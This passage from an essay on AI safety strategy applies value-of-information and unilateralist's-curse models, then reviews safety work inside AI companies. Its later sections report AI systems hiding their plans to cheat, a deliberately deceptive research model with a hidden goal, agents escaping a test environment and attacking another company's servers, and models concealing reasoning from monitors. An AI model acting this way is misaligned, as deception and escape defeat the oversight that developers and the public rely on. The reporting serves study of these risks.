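Krakovna applied this kind of reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. She thought its controversial research was worth having because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

### When a failed trial does damage

Kitcher's chemists do no harm when they fail. Suppose instead that whenever model-building fails, it releases a poison that does damage worth a fraction *d* of the discovery's value. Under the six-four split, model-building fails about 83% of the time, and the split adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of a discovery. The split is then worth making only if

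0.83 × *d* < 0.08,

or if *d* is below about a tenth. So even a modest amount of damage can cancel the advantage of variety.

In a separate model of two rival theories, Kitcher counts a loss only when every scientist backs the wrong theory. If the scientists divide, the worst result is that the question stays open, which he values at zero. A field that divides between lab engagement and pause campaigns could do worse than zero, because the half that is wrong may do harm before the question is settled.

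Mayo-Wilson and colleagues assume, for technical reasons, that no outcome is ever negative. This assumption probably matters less than their standard for success, which a group meets if it eventually settles on a best option, however much it loses and however long it takes. The AI safety field has to care about both losses and time, since it may have only a few years and some mistakes would leave nobody alive to learn from them.

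A strategy that may do harm can still be worth trying if the field finds out soon enough whether it does. Suppose a strategy could run for ten years and has even odds of being good or bad. It does 3 units of good a year if it is good and 5 units of harm a year if it is bad.

| | Total if good | Total if bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever learns which it is | +30 | −50 | −10 |
| The field learns after one year and stops if it is bad | +30 | −5 | +12.5 |
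| The field learns after three years and stops if it is bad | +30 | −15 | +7.5 |
| The field learns after six years and stops if it is bad | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| The field learns after one year but cannot stop | +30 | −50 | −10 |

Committing to the strategy for all ten years has a negative expected value, but trying it for one year and then deciding whether to continue has a positive one. The field keeps the whole gain if the strategy is good and suffers only one year of harm if it is bad. If the field couldn't learn from the first year, its best choice would be to leave the strategy alone, which has a value of 0. Economists call the difference, 12.5 units, the value of information.

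This is a case where individual exclusion could cost the field something. A person considering a one-year job, who counts only what happens during that year, gets

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1

and turns it down. If everyone reasons like this, nobody finds out whether the next nine years would have been worth having.

People who want a good record of their own have a further reason to hold back. Whoever goes first can expect 12.5 from the trial and what follows. Whoever waits for someone else's result, and then spends nine years on the strategy only if it is good, can expect

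0.5 × 9 × 3 = 13.5,

with no chance of having done harm. So each of them would rather go second, and the trial may never start.

If a strategy can be tried on a small scale, the trial risks less harm. A first year at one tenth of the scale risks half a unit instead of five. But a small trial helps only if it resembles the large version. Ten people protesting outside an office may reveal little about how governments would respond to a mass movement, and one researcher inside a company may reveal little about how a hundred would affect its pace.

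### Harm that looks like success

All this assumes that somebody can read the result. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a post from 2026, gives reasons for doubt. It treats a project's impact as the product of two things:

impact = adoption × effectiveness.

Adoption means that people use, cite or pay for the work, and a project's staff can usually tell when adoption is missing. Effectiveness is whether the work reduces the risk, which is much harder to see. A project can win users, citations and funding and still achieve nothing or make matters worse, which the post calls hidden failure. If effectiveness is negative, the formula implies that every new user adds to the harm while the project seems to be doing better.

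A business that sells something useless eventually runs out of customers. A safety project doesn't get this feedback, because its funders are usually not the people it is meant to protect. The post says that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help, so the field can catch some failures in advance. This works less well for sign-uncertain strategies, because experts disagree about them.

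How good does the field's eyesight have to be? Return to the ten-year strategy, and suppose that a review after one year always recognises a good strategy but catches a bad one only with probability *h*. When the review misses, the strategy runs for all ten years. The expected value is

0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × (5*h* + 50(1 − *h*)) = −10 + 22.5*h*,

which is positive only if *h* is above 44%. A review that counted users and citations might catch almost no harmful strategies, and then the trial would do nearly as badly as if nobody had looked.

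Trials sometimes reveal that a strategy does harm. In the "Scared Straight" programmes, American teenagers at risk of committing crimes visited prisons, where inmates told them how terrible life was there. The programmes were popular and seemed sensible, but randomised trials found that they made the teenagers more likely to offend. Trials can also reveal clear benefits. Researchers testing whether circumcision protects men from HIV stopped one trial early because the benefit was already so clear that they wanted to offer the operation to the comparison group.

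Technical AI safety has some of these advantages. A researcher can train two copies of a model, use a safety method on only one and compare them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and cheat anyway. The safety measure backfired, but researchers could measure the effect and discard the model afterwards. Users may also notice harms that developers' tests miss. A commenter on the hidden-failure post, who works in health care, reported being stuck with older models because newer ones reacted so badly when a patient mentioned suicide. This is only one person's account, but a hospital could check for the side effect it describes.

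These cases have a comparison group, many repetitions and an effect that appears quickly. Lab engagement and pause campaigns mostly lack all three. Researchers can test how a message changes opinions, or count how many of a safety team's proposals a company accepts, but both measure something closer to adoption than to effectiveness. Wei Dai's worry that solving a safety problem brings a release forward is just as hard to test, because nobody can observe whether the company would have waited if the problem had remained unsolved.

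Colleagues who disagree about a strategy might still agree on what would count as evidence, and then very little evidence could settle even a wide disagreement. Suppose a supporter gives the strategy a 70% chance of being good and a doubter gives it 30%. If it would do 3 units of good or 5 units of harm, it is worth running only when its chance of being good is above 62.5%. Suppose both also accept that a certain result, such as a company delaying a release on its safety team's advice, is twice as likely if the strategy is good than if it is bad. One such result raises the doubter's estimate to 46%, and a second, independent one raises it to 63%, just above the threshold. A single equally strong result pointing the other way lowers the supporter's estimate to 54%, which is below it.

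But supporters and critics of a strategy often disagree about the evidence too. A supporter of lab engagement may see a delayed release as proof that insiders have influence, while a critic may think the company delayed it to win goodwill and avoid regulation. If each interprets the results as support for their own view, more trials will deepen the disagreement. It would help if they wrote down in advance which results would change their minds. If they can't think of any, the trial won't give them useful information, and there would have to be another reason to run it.

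### Stopping in time

Knowing that a strategy does harm is useful only if someone can end the strategy and most of the harm ends with it. A researcher can leave an AI company, but she can't take back the techniques she taught her colleagues. Campaigners can disband, but if they have convinced one party that AI safety belongs to its opponents, that belief may outlast them. People who regret the field's part in founding the leading AI companies can't undo it now.

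Suppose that when the field stops the bad strategy after one year, some harm continues at *r* units a year for the other nine. The expected value of the trial becomes

0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × (5 + 9*r*) = 12.5 − 4.5*r*,

which is negative once *r* is above about 2.8. So the trial fails if a little more than half of the yearly harm continues after everyone has gone home.

The people involved may also refuse to stop. After a year they have colleagues, salaries and a public position to defend, and they usually know the most about the results. Kitcher found that scientists sometimes need a laboratory director who can move a whole group to a new method at once, because no single person gains by moving alone. Directors and funders in AI safety can end particular projects, but nobody can end a strategy. A one-year grant whose renewal depends on a result agreed beforehand is easier to stop than a movement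 that recruits its own supporters.

Time matters as well. If the strategy could run for *T* years in total and the field learns the truth after one, the trial is worth

0.5 × 3*T* − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5*T* − 2.5.

That is 12.5 when *T* is ten, but only 0.5 when it is two. People who expect very powerful AI within a couple of years therefore have much less to gain from trying strategies that may do harm, even if they could read the results perfectly and stop at once.

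## What goes wrong when anyone may act on their own judgment?

Nobody in AI safety needs permission to try a strategy, and those who object to one can usually only argue against it. So the people working on a disputed strategy are the ones who rate it most highly, and some of them do so because they have made a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help others prepare defences. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He wants the same things as his colleagues. But any of them can publish and nobody can prevent it, so the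 decision falls to the person most optimistic about publishing, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

An auction has the same structure. The bidder who most overrates an item wins it, and probably pays too much. The winner bears that loss, whereas the scientist's mistake harms everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also describe how Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

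### The most optimistic judge decides

In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, *N* people each estimate the value of an act. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error that averages zero. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

Suppose that the act is truly worth −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts wrongly if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is

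1 − 0.841^*N*,

which is 58% for five people and 82% for ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average of all the estimates is about right. But the highest estimate decides, and it tends to rise as the group grows.

People who make this mistake believe, on average, that the act is worth about +0.5. So if the field decides to "let some people pursue" a disputed strategy and waits for volunteers, the volunteers will be the people who most overrate the strategy. A funder can learn very little from their enthusiasm, because a harmful strategy would attract enthusiasts too.

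Letting anyone act on their own judgment also makes good acts more likely to happen. An act truly worth +1 goes ahead 84% of the time if one person decides, and almost always if any of five people may act. Such a group rarely misses a good idea, so its results depend on how many of the available ideas are good.

The figures also hold only if people err independently, which is doubtful in a small field where many people read the same essays and know one another. If half the variance of each person's error is shared by everyone, the chance that at least one of five acts wrongly falls from 58% to 41%.

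### Acts that one person can complete

The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one person's action is enough to affect everyone. One person can publish a dangerous technique, for example, or stage a violent protest that leads the public to see the whole field as violent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, his resignation brought a debate more than a decade old into public view. Within weeks Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown, and some critics had dismissed the warnings as marketing. Coxon did not need his colleagues' agreement to draw public attention to AI safety, whether or not this turns out well.

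Most lab engagement and most pause campaigning is different, because each person who joins adds a little. Take ten people who each have a 16% chance of wrongly favouring an act worth −1, and suppose the act succeeds only if enough of them take part:

| People needed, out of ten | Chance that enough of them make the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

A mass movement that needs half the field behind it is therefore fairly safe from independent mistakes, though not from a mistake that everyone shares. If a strategy needs no minimum number of people and each person adds to the total effort, the amount of effort reflects how many people believe in the strategy, and one very optimistic person can't commit the rest.

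Most strategies include some acts that have little effect when one person does them and others that can have a large effect. A thousand people may march peacefully for a pause, but if one person breaks a window, newspapers may print a picture of that person. Joining an AI company as its two-hundredth safety researcher changes little, but founding a new company can change how hard all the others race. It makes sense to ask for much wider agreement before the second kind of act than before the first.

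### Talking, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good. When any one of them could start or block an initiative alone, each should become less likely to do so, enough that the group is no longer expected to start or block initiatives too often.

People can follow the principle by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may show the outlier what she missed. But she may not know who else is in her position, and if she has made a dangerous discovery, telling them about it may be the act in dispute. Discussion also fails to resolve many disagreements.

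Another way is for each person to discount her own optimism. Bostrom and colleagues calculate by how much for acts whose true values scatter around zero about as widely as people's errors do. In a group of two, each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. If someone estimates that an act is worth +1, her best guess should be +0.5, because half of the usual variation in estimates is error. If she then learns that four equally well-informed people all put the value below zero, her best guess should fall to about −0.5. She should make a similar correction even before she hears from them, because her decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead.

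A third way leaves people's beliefs alone and changes who decides. In the simplest version, the tallest person able to act follows her own judgment and everyone else stays out. Nobody would adopt this rule, but it works better than letting anyone act. In more realistic versions, people defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if she thinks it would pass. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety together. They kept the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

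The table compares these rules for five people whose errors are independent. An act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so a group that always knew which it was would average 0.5.

| Rule | An act worth +1 goes ahead | An act worth −1 goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | almost always | 58% | 0.21 |
| The tallest person decides | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 97% | 11% | 0.43 |
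| A majority decides | 97% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Anyone may block the act | 42% | almost never | 0.21 |

Voting works best, but less well when people share errors. If half the variance of the errors is common to everyone, a majority of five approves the harmful act about 11% of the time, compared with 3% when the errors are independent.

It is also hard to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the people able to undertake the initiative, who are often easy to identify, but they note that this leaves out people who lack the means only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. If only experienced campaigners voted on pause campaigns, or only people with job offers from AI companies voted on lab engagement, many sceptics would have no vote. A wider vote could include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the initiative would affect.

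When a field wants variety, what its members vote on matters as much as who votes. Kitcher's chemists would have chosen X-rays in a vote on which method was better, and nobody would have built models. But they could have voted yes on whether a few of them should build models. Under the principle of conformity, a person may therefore pursue a strategy that most of her colleagues wouldn't choose for themselves, but not one that most of them think nobody should pursue.

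### If everyone knows about the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people in the basic model are irrational because they ignore what other people's silence implies. Its mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of how jurors vote.

Suppose the earlier example has five scientists, and publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist has an impression of which it is, and that impression is right 75% of the time. All five want the group to get it right, but none knows what the others think.

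1. Suppose that each scientist publishes whenever her own impression is favourable.
2. A scientist with a favourable impression notices that her choice matters only if none of the others publishes.
3. If none of them publishes, all four must have unfavourable impressions. The chance that publication is good is then

0.75 × 0.25⁴ / (0.75 × 0.25⁴ + 0.25 × 0.75⁴) ≈ 3.6%.

4. So she should stay silent, even though her own impression is favourable and nobody has told her anything.

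Rational people therefore wouldn't all act on their own impressions, but they wouldn't all stay silent either. If everyone stayed silent whatever they thought, the silence would carry no information, so a scientist with a favourable impression would be back at 75% and should publish.

The solution is to randomise. In the equilibrium where all five scientists follow the same rule, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes 43% of the time. At that rate, the others' silence lowers her confidence that publishing would do good to exactly 50%, so she has no reason to prefer either choice.

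A harmful discovery now gets out about 43% of the time, compared with 76% if everyone acts on her own impression. As the group grows, the 76% rises towards 100%, while the 43% settles at about 42%. So rational people avoid the worst part of the curse, which is that harm becomes almost certain in a large group. But if we also count good discoveries that nobody publishes as mistakes, the five still get it wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% for one scientist deciding alone. A majority vote of all five would get it wrong only 10% of the time, and the post recommends voting.

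Real people seem to manage part of this reasoning. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence. When a conviction had to be unanimous, many people whose evidence suggested innocence voted to convict anyway, roughly as the theory predicts. Group decisions fitted the theory less well.

The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. Some considered realistic scenarios and others played games for money. People usually acted alone too often, because they went ahead when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative.

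In one of the games, a prize was hidden in one of two boxes. Each player got a private clue and was told how reliable it was, and the group opened box A unless at least one player insisted on box B. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game on a computer, using the experiment's results. When the prize is small, the simulated players insist on box B only if they are at least about 76% confident in a group of three, and about 77% in a group of fifty. The best threshold rises from about 75% in the smaller group to 97% in the larger one. If the simulation represents the original players fairly, they were cautious enough in a small group but hardly more cautious in a large one.

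Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the overacting when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. A similar concern for their own record can keep people out of projects that would pool or hedge well. This reluctance is also one of the few natural limits on the curse, so anyone who persuades people to set it aside should replace it with another check, such as a vote.

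### When one person can block

A group that requires everyone's consent has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so he stayed dead. Any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution.

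In the table of rules, if any of five people can block an act, one worth +1 goes ahead only 42% of the time. The average value is 0.21, the same as when anyone may act, because the group avoids more harmful acts but also misses more good ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring a unanimous vote to convict may not protect the innocent. A juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, so she may conclude that they know something she doesn't and join them. In their model, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

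Some people in the field would stop a project if a significant minority of informed colleagues expects it to do significant harm. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on how many people must object and how much harm they must expect. Suppose ten people judge a project and two objections stop it. If people object whenever they put its value below zero, a project worth +1 goes ahead only 51% of the time. If they object only when they put its value below −1, the good project goes ahead 98% of the time and a project worth −1 only 1% of the time. The test therefore works very well if people's errors are independent and it really does require more than one person to expect serious harm.

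AI safety probably has too much of the strategies that anyone can carry out and too little of those that one party can block. A blog post or a stunt costs almost nothing, so anyone can go ahead with one. If only one large funder would consider an expensive project, that funder can veto it. If several funders might pay for it, the project is closer to the first case, because only the most optimistic of them needs to agree.

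### Has acting alone mostly been good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the historical record favours people who defied their peers. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing jobs and funding. The post concludes that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that critics of a risky act should argue about its specific harms.

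Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear the world would have been better if everyone had followed their principle, and that most of Ellsberg's peers with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. But people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. And if past societies were far too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done good by pushing them towards the right amount of independence, though it could still do harm where people are already bold.

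A comment on the post gives a stronger reply. The curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Slaveholders didn't share Tubman's goal, so their opposition was no evidence that she had misjudged her plans. In many of the other famous cases, the opponents also had different goals. Members of the AI safety field share more of their goals, so when most of them think a campaign will backfire, the person planning it has more reason to listen.

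Mistaken judgments also do less harm when later checks can catch them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs also benefit society by trying ideas that most people think worthless, even though most entrepreneurs fail. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. A safety project that only wastes its donors' money is like a failed start-up, but a protest that may turn a political party against AI regulation isn't tested before the public sees it.

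Conformity can do harm too, but the harm is easy to overlook because nobody sees the results of a project that never started. After Palmer's study of stomach ulcers, for example, a rule of deferring to the majority would have made it even harder to resume the search for bacteria. Conformity can also spoil the votes meant to prevent the unilateralist's curse. If nine people out of ten take their opinion from the same respected researcher, a vote counts his judgment nine times. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want people to keep disagreeing openly and to defer only when they act. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow if people who disagree lose their friends and funding.

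### Ten groups that speak for digital minds

A recent essay, *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, applies the idea to a cause close to AI safety. Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or other mental states that matter morally, and their advocates want to prevent people from mistreating them. In one example, ten advocacy organisations each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time. AI companies announce systems that are much more likely than earlier ones to matter morally, and each organisation has to decide whether to make the subject a national political issue now or wait until the science is better. Waiting is the right choice, and nine of them see this, but the tenth goes ahead.

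If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wait is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The essay suggests having critics check a plan for flaws before anyone acts on it. If critics inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3%, the chance that all ten wait rises to 74%. These figures are invented, and ten organisations that consult the same critics might all make the same mistake. But the example shows how much a group can gain from better checking, even if nobody gives up the right to act.

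At the original error rate, requiring two organisations instead of one to start a movement lowers the chance of a mistaken start from 65% to 26%. The risk is still serious, so finding one ally is not much reassurance.

The essay also explains why reality may be worse than the basic model. People tend to overrate their own ideas, and those most willing to take risks will act alone more often. People with poor judgment will also start more bad projects and may run them badly, so an unwise project may do more damage than it would if someone careful ran it.

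Similarly, if an organisation launches a campaign years before any of its peers would, that is some evidence that it is too early. It should judge the campaign as if everyone else had considered it and decided to wait.

### Why the others stayed out

How much the curse should worry someone depends on why her colleagues have refused the strategy. Suppose she thinks it could do harm but has a positive expected value (situation 1). If her colleagues refused because they expect net harm, their refusal is evidence against her estimate, and may lower it enough to make a small positive value negative. If they agree with her estimate and are only protecting their own records or integrity, her best guess in the earlier example would stay at +0.5 instead of falling to −0.5. She can ask them which reason they had.

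In situation 2 the expected value is negative, and anyone who judges this correctly stays out. The risk comes from someone who mistakenly judges it to be positive. She may defend the strategy as part of a hedge, but she can overrate the hedge as easily as the strategy, so other people should check her estimates of both.

The model fits situation 3 less well because it gives each person a single estimate, while the evidence supports only a range of values on both sides of zero. The maximality rule then allows people either to act or to refrain, so a colleague's decision to refrain is little evidence about the strategy. Temperament will probably determine who acts, and how much the field pursues the strategy will depend on how many bold people it has. A vote can settle who gets to decide, but it can't provide knowledge that none of the voters has.

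The curse applies most directly to situation 4, where people have definite and opposed views. If they share a goal, supporters of lab engagement and of a pause campaign should each treat the other side's estimate as evidence, and the average of all the estimates is probably better than either extreme. If they disagree because they want different things, for example because one side would accept more concentrated power in return for more safety from AI, averaging doesn't help, because neither side has made an error for the other to correct, but they may still be able to bargain. The digital minds essay describes one organisation that wants to start a mass movement and another that wants to lobby Congress, each believing that the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would prefer patient technical work to having the two plans at once, so each can agree to give up its own plan if the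 other does the same.

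## Has working with AI companies helped or harmed?

People worried about AI have worked with the leading companies since those companies began, so this strategy has a longer record than most of the field's disputed strategies. Supporters hope it will produce safety research on models that outsiders can't use, better policies in companies and governments, and staff who can warn the public or refuse to go along. Critics fear that it speeds up AI development, gives the companies credibility they haven't earned, and turns independent experts into employees. There is some evidence for each effect, but it is much harder to tell what would have happened if the same people had stayed away.

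### Starting the companies

Shane Legg already thought advanced AI might end humanity when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the first large donors to AI safety, also invested.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control AI alone. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Sam Altman later wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021, seven OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*,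 they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning.

Somebody would probably have built large language models anyway. Google researchers published the design behind them in 2017, and plenty of investors had no interest in AI safety. But the models might have come years later, leaving more time to prepare.

Meta, a leading company without such founders, offers some idea of what difference they made. When 80,000 Hours substantially revised its advice in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent DeepMind had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and Meta had not. So the founders probably did affect what the companies' leaders believe, but it is less clear whether they made the companies less dangerous. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Jacob Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, said people there understand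 the stakes but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. OpenAI's founders had thought something similar about Google, and each new company gave the others one more competitor.

### Research that needs access

Some safety experiments need a company's own models. According to Vox, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was working in 2023 on a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users. It would have one goal that users knew about and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the deception. If it didn't, a company could train a model in the usual way and still end up with one that deceived people. Outsiders could try something similar on models that anyone can download, but those have usually been less capable than the leading companies' own models.

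However, a researcher can have access without working at the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) says the attack was much larger and more severe than first reported. But METR needed help from inside OpenAI, where safety researcher Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigation.

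Employees can also put research into practice. Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, he listed among his achievements developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production. If he had turned the job down, Anthropic would have hired someone else, and its policy would still have required such defences. He may have made them better or got them into production sooner, but nobody knows by how much, or whether they have stopped an attack. Sharma also wrote that staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most.

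### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic (2026) says its safety policy led it to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says the policy influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such frameworks. GovAI agrees that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. But the British government was also asking the leading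 companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. It now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals aren't binding. It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

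Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't call the risk low, but those results didn't prove the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that one company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards by itself, such as protection against theft by the most capable state hackers. In a remark Semafor repeats, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

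In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. That goes too far, because the policy did produce safeguards while they were affordable. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. People who joined the company because of the promise should lower their estimate of how much safety-minded staff can achieve against commercial pressure.

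It is unclear how much one company would have achieved by pausing alone. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands to lift some restrictions on military use of its models. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) takes this as a sign that when one company refuses, another is likely to step in. But a rival can't always step in so quickly, and a company may hold back for its own reasons. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

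### Staff who warn or refuse

People took Coxon's September 2026 warning seriously because he had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. Four days after he posted it, Amodei backed a slowdown and said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Some of this might have happened without Coxon, who probably affected the timing more than the direction. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, and more than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei, had backed an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The companies also had something to gain. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes them as using Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed investors.

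Those who stay can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company accused them of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a further, significant breach of trust that their published letter didn't mention, and denied that the decision had anything to do with their raising safety concerns. OpenAI added that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

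The researchers give a different account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was part of his job. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

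OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired haven't published enough to settle who is right, but the harm to safety work is clearer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an outside observer who considered the three central to the METR investigation and to a shared standard for keeping AI systems monitorable. If OpenAI's account is true, confidentiality rules limit what an insider can tell outsiders, and if the researchers' account is true, the company punished them for doing what safety advocates hope insiders will do. Either way, they lost their influence inside OpenAI when the company stopped trusting them.

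In November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the strongest internal models (summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Some of these models concealed their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. To strengthen security, it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

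Without worried people inside the companies, the public would probably have learned much less about these models. Members of Congress called for oversight after the report appeared. But the sources' concern did not stop either company from building the models. Anonymous accounts also can't show how many colleagues disagree.

### How much faster?

Safety work can speed up AI because people buy and build on systems that do what they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but notes that experts disagree about which research does.

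One adviser it quotes tries to put a number on a single person's effect. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about 1/6,000 to the total. Suppose that each year of her work brings dangerous AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half, and that losing a full year of preparation would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Her contribution to the speed-up then costs

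2 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.00033 percentage points,

or about 1 chance in 300,000. If the safety work she does that year lowers the risk by more than this, she does good on balance.

The estimate is very rough. Someone at a leading company may speed up progress a hundred times as much as the average conference author, which would raise the estimated harm to 1 in 3,000. The adviser also excluded large actors, such as leading labs and funders, from the argument. 80,000 Hours is wary of the whole argument because people can use such reasoning to excuse unethical work.

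A reply to the essay against joining any frontier lab, *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning that might make* a lab job worthwhile, argues that if a lab can solve alignment, the benefits of working on it there would far exceed the harm from any speed-up in AI development. The original essay, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, questions whether a lab can. It points out that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and argues that one more researcher is unlikely to change the odds much. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much good the research does, and only partly about how much it speeds up AI development.

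### Reputation and silence

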